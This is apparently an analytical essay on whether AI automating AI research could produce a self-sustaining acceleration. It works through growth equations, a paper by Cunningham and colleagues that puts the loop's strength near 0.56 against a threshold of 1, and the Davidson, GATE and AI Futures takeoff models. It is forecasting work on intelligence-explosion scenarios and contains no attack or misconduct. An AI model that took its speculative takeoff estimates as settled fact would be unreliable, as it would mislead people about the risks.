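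They think that in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this, since the doubling it estimated applied only to well-specified tasks.

The reply shows that a weak effect on the economy is compatible with a fast takeoff, but it isn't evidence that one is coming. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the clean line between the two kinds of capability is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include mathematics and most programming as well as algorithms, and a system built to score well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from very little data, which would make AI better at everything.

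Narrowness can also slow the loop. AI that is good at concrete, measurable improvements might remain poor at making major breakthroughs or judging which directions are worth pursuing. If AI research needs those abilities too, the loop would lack the same skills that insurers are waiting for, and slow adoption elsewhere would be evidence of a slower takeoff after all.

### How adoption pays for compute

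Customers' spending on AI contributes to the feedback loop because it pays for the chips that companies use for training runs and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues say that such effects are "self-evidently already occurring" at the level of individual companies. They cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, with Anthropic an outlier.

A rough calculation shows how much the speed of adoption could affect algorithmic progress. Suppose a company always spends the same share of its revenue on experiment compute, and chip prices don't change. After three years, it would have 27 times as much compute if revenue triples every year, and 8 times as much if revenue doubles. If research labor is the same in both cases, Redwood Research's formula, which has an exponent of 0.45 on compute, implies that algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast in the first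 case as in the second. This difference is substantial, but smaller than the one between weak and strong feedback from AI labor.

Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Adoption data therefore matters less directly, through its effect on investors. Investors who read that nine in ten executives see no effect from AI may provide less money, which would slow research before any customer had left. If investors stay optimistic, research spending can exceed revenue for years.

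The share of firms that use AI is a poor guide to revenue. A thousand firms that each pay for a chatbot subscription count for more in the Census figures than one software company that runs AI agents around the clock, but they may bring AI companies much less money. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. Money also buys compute only where companies can build data centers, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026.

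### Adoption inside AI companies

AI companies' own adoption matters most for the core feedback loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI models that write code for its staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would mean very different things for research.

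Anthropic's figure is easier to interpret. In September 2026, the company used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI was involved in 1.4% of work across the US economy in mid-2026. Leading work is a stricter standard than being involved in it, so the real gap is probably larger than these numbers suggest. This gap weakens the argument that AI companies must reorganize as slowly as everyone else.

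Extending the curve into the future is much harder. The table shows five curves that pass through both points if the February figure is exactly 1%. An S-curve starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling.

| Curve through 1% in February and 26% in August | December 2026 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 228% | |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 79% | 99.8% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 50% | 47% | 50% |
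| Straight line | 43% | 76% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 30% | 30% | 30% |

The exponential curve passes 100% in November 2026, so it is wrong as a forecast. The other curves are all possible, and two data points aren't enough to choose between them. The starting point is also uncertain. If Claude led 0.1% of the work in February instead of 1%, the S-curve with a 100% ceiling would reach 95% by December, not 79%.

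The right ceiling depends on the remaining work. If AI can take over each kind of research task in turn, the natural ceiling is 100%. If some tasks require judgment that current training methods don't produce, the curve could flatten far below that, though its early part would look the same. METR found that in October, AI could not by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. This doesn't rule out any of the four remaining curves, since Claude could lead half of the work without leading the most important parts.

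The share can also rise without researchers handing over any of their projects. If they keep leading the same 100 projects and Claude adds 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 35 of 135, or 26%. These would be Cadillac tasks on a large scale, and they might add little to progress.

Even when people do hand work over, the share they hand over doesn't measure speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the old work instantly and without supervision, research labor would be at most 1.35 times as productive. At 79%, the limit would be 4.8 times, and at 95% it would be 20 times. Going from 79% to 95% would therefore raise the limit far more than going from 1% to 26%, although it adds fewer percentage points.

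Another estimate from Anthropic for December 2026 would be informative if the same model did the rating, since a newer model might rate the same work differently. A figure near 80% would strongly favor the S-curve that ends in full automation. A figure around 45% would fit both the straight line and the S-curve that stops at half, and it could take until mid-2027 to tell those two apart.

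## What do structural models of AI research predict?

Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, and many curves fit those two points. Structural models narrow the choice with assumptions about how AI, research and algorithms depend on one another. Several of the main takeoff models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain long-run economic growth.

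### The Jones equation

Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the amount by which it rises per year, and $R$ research effort. Then

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta},$$

where $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's research. The exponent $\beta$ is above zero if ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$.

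If effort stays constant, progress slows. With $\beta = 1$, if efficiency doubles in the first year, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four. Growth stays steady only if effort rises fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, which requires $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, where $g_R$ is the growth rate of effort. The ratio $g_A/g_R = \lambda/\beta$ is the return to research. If the return is 1, effort has to triple every year for efficiency to triple every year.

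A one-time boost to research effort therefore speeds up progress only temporarily, and for progress to stay fast, AI's contribution has to keep growing. Suppose the return is 1 and AI permanently doubles research effort, which otherwise keeps growing as before. Algorithms improve faster for a while, but growth then falls back to its old rate, leaving efficiency twice as high as it would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of less than eight months.

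The AI Futures Project's earlier model, published with its scenario *AI 2027*, implied that a lasting twofold boost to research would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption. Correcting it, along with lowering their estimates of how much early AI helps, made their forecast date for a superhuman coder about two years later.

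### When AI does all the research

The simplest way to close the loop is to let AI replace every researcher. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a version in which AI labor equals the number of chips, $K$, times efficiency, $A$. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI workers. Putting $R = KA$ into the Jones equation gives

$$\dot{A} = \delta K^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

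With a fixed number of chips, growth speeds up if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning the return to research is above 1. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year.

| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ($\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$) | 12 months | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 1 ($\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 1$) | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
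| 2 ($\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$) | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 41 months.

Eth and Davidson's 2025 argument that AI progress could accelerate without extra chips depends on the return being above 1. This condition is much easier to meet if researchers don't need more experiments. If effort is proportional to $L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$, as in Redwood Research's formula, and experiment compute $E$ stays fixed, doubling the AI workforce $L$ raises effort only 1.46-fold, so the return has to be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate.

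Extra copies of an AI may also add less to research than extra people would. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of computing per run. Human contributors' work cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The test covered only one task, and newer models may do better, but the result is evidence against assuming that a million AI workers would contribute as much as a million human researchers.

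On the other hand, the equation counts only the number of AI workers. Ord points out that it describes an explosion of labor, not intelligence, which makes it something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make AI smarter.

### The acceleration condition

AI hasn't replaced researchers yet, so Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that only adds to human effort. Let $c$ be the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms improve by 1%, and $e$ the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%. A 1% improvement in algorithms then changes the rate of discovery by $(1-\beta)$% directly and by another $\lambda e c$% through better AI.

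Progress accelerates if the rate of discovery rises by a larger percentage than the stock of algorithms does:

$$(1-\beta) + \lambda e c > 1, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times e \times c > 1.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the strength of the core feedback loop. It is the product of the return to research, the response of effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithms. If it is below 1, progress slows once the number of people and chips stops growing.

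Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the ECI, so $e$ is the proportional gain in research effort per ECI point. They then fill in the numbers:

1. **Return to research: 1.** Pretraining algorithms have improved about threefold a year, and AI companies' staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year as well, so $\ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$.
2. **Response of capability to algorithms: 6.5.** This is the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of training compute, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
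3. **Response of effort to capability: unknown.** For the loop to reach a strength of 1, it must be at least $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$.

The threshold is therefore about 15% more research effort per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had shown that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from AI, which works out to $\ln 4 / 16 \approx 0.087$, or about 9% per point. The loop's strength is then about 0.56, well short of 1.

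They consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and it describes people's productivity, while the condition concerns total research effort. With an exponent of 0.55 on labor, a 9% gain in labor raises effort by only 5%. These points all make 15% seem further away. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

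### If algorithms improve tenfold a year

The return to research is just as uncertain, and here the error could be in the opposite direction. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of algorithmic progress but calibrate their model with only one. The table shows what the others imply if research effort still grows threefold a year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
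|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year (pretraining, at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3x a year (pretraining, used in the paper) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5x a year (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10x a year (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

Anson Ho of Epoch AI published the tenfold estimate in February 2026. Using it reverses the paper's conclusion, because 9% is above the 7% threshold. The conclusion changes at around sevenfold growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho's estimate and stress that their inputs are uncertain, but they don't report that this estimate would reverse their conclusion.

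An estimate that covers all stages of training is arguably a better match, because the ECI scores finished models. But growth in effort and growth in efficiency have to be measured over the same period. By 2026, AI was adding to research effort, and OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute that went to AI coding. If total effort grew fivefold a year, tenfold progress implies a return of only 1.4 and a threshold of 11%.

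The tenfold figure also fits poorly with the rest of the calibration. If capability depends on compute and algorithms in the way the paper assumes, the ECI should rise each year by 6.5 times the sum of their growth rates. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Combined with threefold annual algorithmic progress, that implies a rise of about 17 ECI points a year, and with tenfold progress, about 25. The highest public score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year.

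So if algorithms improve tenfold a year, some other number must be wrong. The response of 6.5 could be too high. Lowering it to 3.9 would match the observed ECI trend, but it would also raise the threshold to 12%, and the loop would again be too weak. Or training compute may have almost stopped growing, in which case 6.5 could be right and the threshold would be 7%. There is little public data on training compute since 2024, so we can't yet tell which explanation is correct. I think the paper's conclusion is more likely right than wrong for the period it covers, but it deserves much less confidence than a gap between 9% and 15% suggests.

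### Evidence since September

Cunningham and colleagues dated their paper September 15. Seven weeks later, METR published its assessment that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

The paper's 9% is an average since February 2025, but whether progress is accelerating now depends on the most recent ECI points. Suppose Anthropic's best models gained ten points between spring and October 2026. The table combines the earlier estimates of labor uplift for those two dates. Each gain is a difference in logarithms divided by the number of points, as in the paper. The last column uses the exponent of 0.55.

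| Uplift in spring | Uplift in October | Labor gained per ECI point | Research effort gained per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 10 (Cotra) | 9% | 5% |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 10 (Cotra) | 14% | 8% |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 10 (Cotra) | 19% | 10% |
| 1.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.7 (other causes subtracted) | 9% | 5% |

Only one of the figures is above 15%, and it ignores the need for experiment compute. Two of the figures for research effort are above 7%, while the paper's own 9% is only 5% when converted to research effort, so the new evidence makes the loop look somewhat stronger than before. But Greenblatt's low estimate for the spring contributes as much to this result as Cotra's high estimate for October. If the models gained 15 points instead of 10, every figure would be a third lower.

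The pace can double even if the loop is below the threshold, because the loop still amplifies the growth from hiring people and buying chips. Suppose this growth alone would improve algorithms by 1%. With a loop strength of 0.56, the better algorithms lead to another 0.56% through better AI, which leads to another 0.31%, and so on. The total is $1/(1-0.56) \approx 2.3$%.

In the long run, then, algorithms improve 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help. At a strength of 0.8 the factor is 5, and at 0.9 it is 10. The full effect takes time to build up. In the simplest version of the model, with $\lambda = \beta = 1$ and fixed training compute, a loop that reached a strength of 0.56 in February 2025 would make algorithmic progress about 1.9 times as fast by October 2026.

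METR's estimate is for overall progress, which may require algorithms to improve about 2.5 times as fast, so the comparison is rough. Still, a loop at little more than half the critical strength could explain much of what METR found. If hiring and chip purchases stopped growing, a loop below the threshold would slow down, while one above it would keep accelerating. Crossing the threshold need not feel like a sudden break, because amplification could already make progress several times faster just below it.

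### From training compute to research taste

Other models describe automation in more detail. Tom Davidson's 2023 model includes an estimate of how much *effective compute*, meaning training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, an AI needs to automate all tasks. It divides software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises. This automation speeds up research, which raises effective compute further, following an equation like Jones's.

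With Davidson's own parameters, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that newer data moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The mechanism hasn't changed, so the shift comes from the inputs, and the forecast's accuracy depends on them.

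Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) treats automation similarly and adds a model of the whole economy. Each year, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, chips, research and other investment. As AI automates more tasks, output grows, and the planner can afford more chips. Expanding too quickly is costly, and tasks that AI can't yet do limit the gains from automating the others. With median parameters, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. It doesn't include data as a separate input, and a planner who maximizes everyone's consumption is a poor description of companies racing each other. Neither model's developers claim that it works well after AI has fully automated AI research, the period that matters most for takeoff.

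The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 does cover that period. It has three stages:

1. AI improves until it can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI gets better at *research taste*, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The stage ends when its taste matches that of the best human researcher, so that AI can do all of the research.
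3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or runs into limits.

Coding matters less and less after the first stage, because a company that can implement any experiment immediately still has a limited number of chips to run it on. Better research taste still helps, because it gets more out of each experiment. The model's key test is whether improvements in taste, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research take less time than the last. This depends on how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than typical researchers do, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

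With the median parameters from Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, so if the first took 12 months, the next two would take about 14 and 17. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17% of the simulations, each doubling takes at most about 0.7 times as long as the one before, which is the ratio in the *AI 2027* model. At exactly that ratio, if the first doubling took 12 months, infinitely many would occur within 40 months.

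The full model also includes growth in compute, so takeoff can be fast even when taste alone isn't enough. It gives a 26% chance of getting from full automation of coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. Lifland's own forecasts are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

How quickly AI's taste improves is hard to measure, and the original estimate was based on how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills. Cunningham and colleagues cite some direct evidence from an Anthropic test of decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The win rate improved, but it doesn't measure how much more an experiment is worth when AI chooses it.

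In 2026, Lifland of the AI Futures Project raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves, which makes takeoff faster in the project's model. The project also added to the model the time it takes to train a new AI before better algorithms have any effect, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How long does each cycle take?

Ord's paper is mainly about the time needed to go around the loop, which it calls the *generation time*. In the Jones equation, this time is zero because any improvement in algorithms immediately increases the AI workforce. In practice, someone has to train and test a new model first.

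Suppose each generation takes four months, and the first multiplies capability by 10, the second by 100, the third by 1,000 and so on. Capability is then a million times higher after one year and $10^{21}$ times higher after two, but it is still finite at every date. It can go to infinity in finite time only if the length of a generation approaches zero.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, even in an equation with no delay. For example, if $\dot{A} = A \log A$, a quantity that starts at 2 is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, and 1.1 million after three. The Jones equation can't produce such a curve when inputs are fixed, because $A$ reaches infinity in finite time whenever its exponent is above 1. That result comes from economists' choice of a power function, and no data on AI research supports that choice over $A \log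 A$.

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects growth to become literally infinite. Ord notes that a curve heading for infinity can still accurately describe much of the rise before other factors dominate. For practical purposes, the generation time matters more than the type of curve. If training takes several months, no amount of feedback can produce a takeoff within a few weeks unless AI finds ways to improve without long training runs.

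### Loops through chips and the wider economy

The models above mostly assume a fixed or predetermined supply of chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek let several fields of research improve one another and economic growth fund more research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues take their condition for economic feedback from that paper.

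Several loops can together cause an acceleration that none would cause alone. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise the rate of algorithmic discovery by 0.6% and the rate at which the stock of chips grows by 0.5%. Suppose also that 1% more chips raise the second rate by 0.7% and the first by 0.3%. Neither algorithms nor chips would accelerate without the other, because 0.6 and 0.7 are both below 1. They fall short by 0.4 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.12. The effects that each has on the other multiply to $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Since 0.15 is larger than 0.12, both accelerate. (In general, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects exceeds 1.)

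Cunningham and colleagues haven't calibrated the economic loops, but their equations can be used to roughly calculate their strength for a single AI company that spends its revenue on chips. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the highest ECI score rose by about 14 points a year, so revenue grew by about 8% per point. If better models caused all of this growth, the loop through training compute has a strength of about $0.08 \times 6.5 \approx 0.5$. A second loop, in which revenue pays for experiment compute, adds about 0.2 if compute has a weight of 0.45 in research. Adding the core loop's 0.56 brings the total to about 1.3, above the threshold.

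I wouldn't put much weight on that total. Part of the revenue growth came from customers finding uses for existing models. If better models caused only half of the growth, the total falls to 0.9. The calculation also assumes that a company can buy any number of chips at the same price, which becomes less realistic as the whole industry expands. But it shows that the 9% and 15% figures have a narrow scope. AI progress could speed up through revenue and chips even if the core loop is too weak to speed it up alone. This would not be a self-sustaining acceleration as defined here, because compute would be growing.

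### Comparing the models

| Model | What AI automates | What limits growth | Deciding parameter | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | A growing share of software and hardware research, then the economy | Compute, harder ideas | Effective compute needed to go from 20% to 100% of tasks | About 50% chance that this takes under three years |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | All AI software research | Harder ideas | Whether the return to research is above 1 | Progress could accelerate without more chips |
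| *GATE* (2025) | Tasks across the economy | Cost of fast investment, tasks AI can't do | Effective compute needed for full automation | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures (December 2025) | Coding, then research taste | Experiment compute, harder ideas | How quickly AI's research taste improves | Taste alone makes doublings faster in 38% of runs |
| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) | Research in several linked fields | Harder ideas in each field | Combined strength of all the loops | Loops can accelerate together when none would alone |
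| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | Part of AI research | People, compute, data | Research effort gained per ECI point | About 9%, against a threshold of 15% |

We shouldn't count these models as six independent pieces of evidence that takeoff could be fast, because Davidson worked on three of them and most assume, in some form, that research has constant elasticities. If that assumption fails when AI takes over research, all the models that rely on it will be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures forecasters, wrote in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than evidence about the parameters. The calibration above only partly supports this, since changing one parameter, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, reversed its conclusion without any change to the model.

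## Can the models' parameters be estimated?

Nearly every number in a structural model of takeoff is a reduced-form measurement, including the growth rate that can reverse the conclusion of Cunningham and colleagues. Researchers have to estimate the exponents from past data, as the household estimated its heat loss from the notebook.

| Parameter | Measurement behind it | Assumption that turns one into the other |
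|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labor and compute | Compute per employee and relative prices | Companies buy research at the lowest cost |
| Weight of compute in research | A company's research budget | The same |
| Return to research | Growth in efficiency and in effort | Both growth rates are steady |
| Response of capability to algorithms | ECI scores and training compute | Better algorithms work like more compute |
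| Response of effort to capability | Staff surveys | People judge their own speedup correctly |

### Can labor replace experiments?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provides the first estimate of how easily labor and compute can replace each other at leading AI companies. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

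Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whichever input has become cheaper, and the size of that reaction reveals $\sigma$:

$$\ln\frac{E}{L} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $E$ is experiment compute, $L$ is staff, $w$ is the wage and $r$ is the price of compute. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff, compute per employee rises sixfold when $\sigma = 2.58$, doubles when $\sigma = 1$, and stays the same when $\sigma = 0$.

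Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute at 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest model, since a result from a small model may not hold for a big one, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

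The same facts can produce both answers. Suppose a company's staff stays constant while the price of compute relative to wages falls to a quarter of what it was. The company's experiment compute and its largest training run both grow 36-fold. In the first version, compute per employee rose 36-fold as its relative price fell fourfold, so $\sigma = \ln 36 / \ln 4 \approx 2.6$. In the second, a full-scale experiment uses 36 times as much compute at a quarter of the price, so it costs nine times as much relative to wages. The company still runs as many full-scale experiments per employee as before, so $\sigma = 0$. We can't tell from the records whether the company bought more compute because it was cheaper or because its experiments had to be bigger.

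If $\sigma$ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the regression changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if the first version is right. Their lack of direct data on experiment compute weakens this argument. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Training compute is therefore on both sides of the second regression, which would distort the estimate even if the first version were right. The assumption also gives every company the same number of full-scale experiments in every year of the decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make their second estimate badly wrong.

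The ratio may not even be right for 2024. It assumes that experiments used a third as much compute as final training runs, but the later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments implies that they used nine times as much. The error would cancel out of the regression if it were constant, but not if the true ratio drifted over the decade. The other data are rough too. Headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

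Better records would not solve a deeper problem, which is that compute got cheaper over this decade while models got bigger. No company in the data trained ever larger models while chips became more expensive. Haavelmo's two linear trends had the same defect. The causation may also run from compute to wages. If researchers learn to make good use of more chips, a company will both pay them more and buy more chips, and in the regression this will look like a reaction to prices. Whitfill and Wu tried to avoid this by using local wages for skilled workers instead of the wages the companies paid, and got similar estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

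They also reran both versions on subsets of the data. The first estimate ranged from 1.49 (2020 onward) to 2.64 (without 2024), and the second was never above zero. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, although it is below 1 instead of above it. The difference may be small in practice, because with equal weights and fixed compute, an elasticity of 0.89 would still let unlimited labor raise research effort about 300-fold.

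### What would a doubling rule out?

Suppose labor and compute have equal weights and compute stays at 1. Research effort is $L^{0.5}$ under Cobb-Douglas and $2L/(1+L)$ when $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Labor | Cobb-Douglas | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |

A study of teams with twice the usual labor would have to detect a difference of 6% to tell these curves apart.

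The second curve never reaches 2, so if research effort doubled while compute stayed at 1, we could rule out an elasticity of 0.5 or less, even without knowing how much labor had grown. For any $\sigma$ below 1, the ceiling with equal weights is $2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, so a tripling would rule out elasticities up to 0.61 and a tenfold rise those up to 0.77. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of about 0.83, at which unlimited AI labor would make software progress about 30 times as fast, and a doubling is no evidence against a ceiling that high.

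The test also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.5$ is only 1.5, and a doubling would rule out elasticities up to 0.63.

Growth in compute weakens the test quickly. If compute rises by half, the ceiling at $\sigma = 0.5$ rises from 2 to 3, and research effort doubles when labor rises 3-fold, compared with 2.7-fold under Cobb-Douglas. To tell the two apart, an observer would need to know the labor uplift to within about 10%, but estimates for Anthropic in October 2026 range from about 2.5 to 10. METR's findings at Anthropic therefore can't settle how strong the compute bottleneck is without figures for experiment compute.

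### The return to research from two growth rates

The previous section's estimates of the return to research divided the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Taking the logarithm of the growth rate in the Jones equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

$$\frac{\dot{g}_A}{g_A} = \lambda g_R - \beta g_A.$$

On a *balanced growth path*, where growth rates are constant, the left side is zero and $g_A/g_R$ equals the return, $\lambda/\beta$. The ratio is below the return when progress is speeding up, because the left side is then positive, and above it when progress is slowing down.

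Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the true return is 1, and efficiency and effort both triple every year. AI then makes effort grow ninefold a year. Efficiency is still tripling at first, so the ratio drops to 0.5. It recovers to 0.75 after six months and 0.9 after a year. If $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 0.25 instead, the true return is still 1, but the ratio reaches only 0.63 after a year.

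An estimate made from 2026 data would therefore probably be too low, assuming progress has sped up. Correcting it requires separate values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$, and steady historical growth provides very little information about either one alone. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows this with US data for 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, which gives a return of 0.27. A full statistical model gave nearly the same answer, 0.25.

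The separate exponents were harder to estimate. Productivity and research inputs had a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data contained only about as much information as three independent observations ($67 \times (1 - 0.974^2) \approx 3.4$). Erdil and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and $\lambda$ at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. They couldn't reject, at the usual 5% level, a $\lambda$ of zero, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity. Hardly anyone believes that, but the reasons to reject it have to come from outside these two series.

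The data on AI are even thinner. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured research effort by the number of papers published in three fields. They had only an average growth rate of efficiency for each field, so they used a method of Erdil and colleagues that starts from a wide range of plausible values and narrows it as far as the data allow. Their central estimates of the return were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both extended below 1, one of them to 0.38.

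Their second estimate used OpenAI's own inputs from late 2022 on. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while efficiency across the field roughly tripled. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, the return is

$$\frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96,$$

where each growth rate is a logarithm. This is close to the value of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues used.

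All these estimates assume that research effort as a whole, including compute, can keep growing. If compute is fixed and only AI labor grows, each estimate falls to a third of its value under a Cobb-Douglas function, which puts every central estimate below 1. The function's weight on compute, 0.67, comes largely from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. With Redwood Research's weight of 0.45 instead, the highest central estimate stays just above 1. Whether AI could speed up its own progress with fixed compute may therefore depend on a weight based largely on one company's budget.

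Neither proxy for effort captures all the relevant research. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research inputs grew more slowly in universities than in companies. If so, the true return is higher than 0.96. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an error that would make the estimates too high. Compute grew rapidly throughout the period, and some of the progress attributed to research may have needed that growth.

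The separate exponents also determine how fast a takeoff would be. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. But a $\lambda$ above 1 would mean that researchers working at the same time make each other more productive, with no duplicated effort, and Ho and Whitfill call their values unrealistic. If $\lambda$ were lowered to 1 and the return stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months.

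### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Dividing one growth rate by another also assumes that efficiency has a single growth rate. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which algorithms were responsible.

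They took a small *transformer*, the type of neural network behind current language models, and replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones. Each time, they measured how much more computing the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from an older type of network called an *LSTM* to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so multiplying gains from different papers can greatly exaggerate their joint effect. Even with generous allowances for improvements they didn't test, the total efficiency gain for small models stayed under 100-fold.

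Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could account for.

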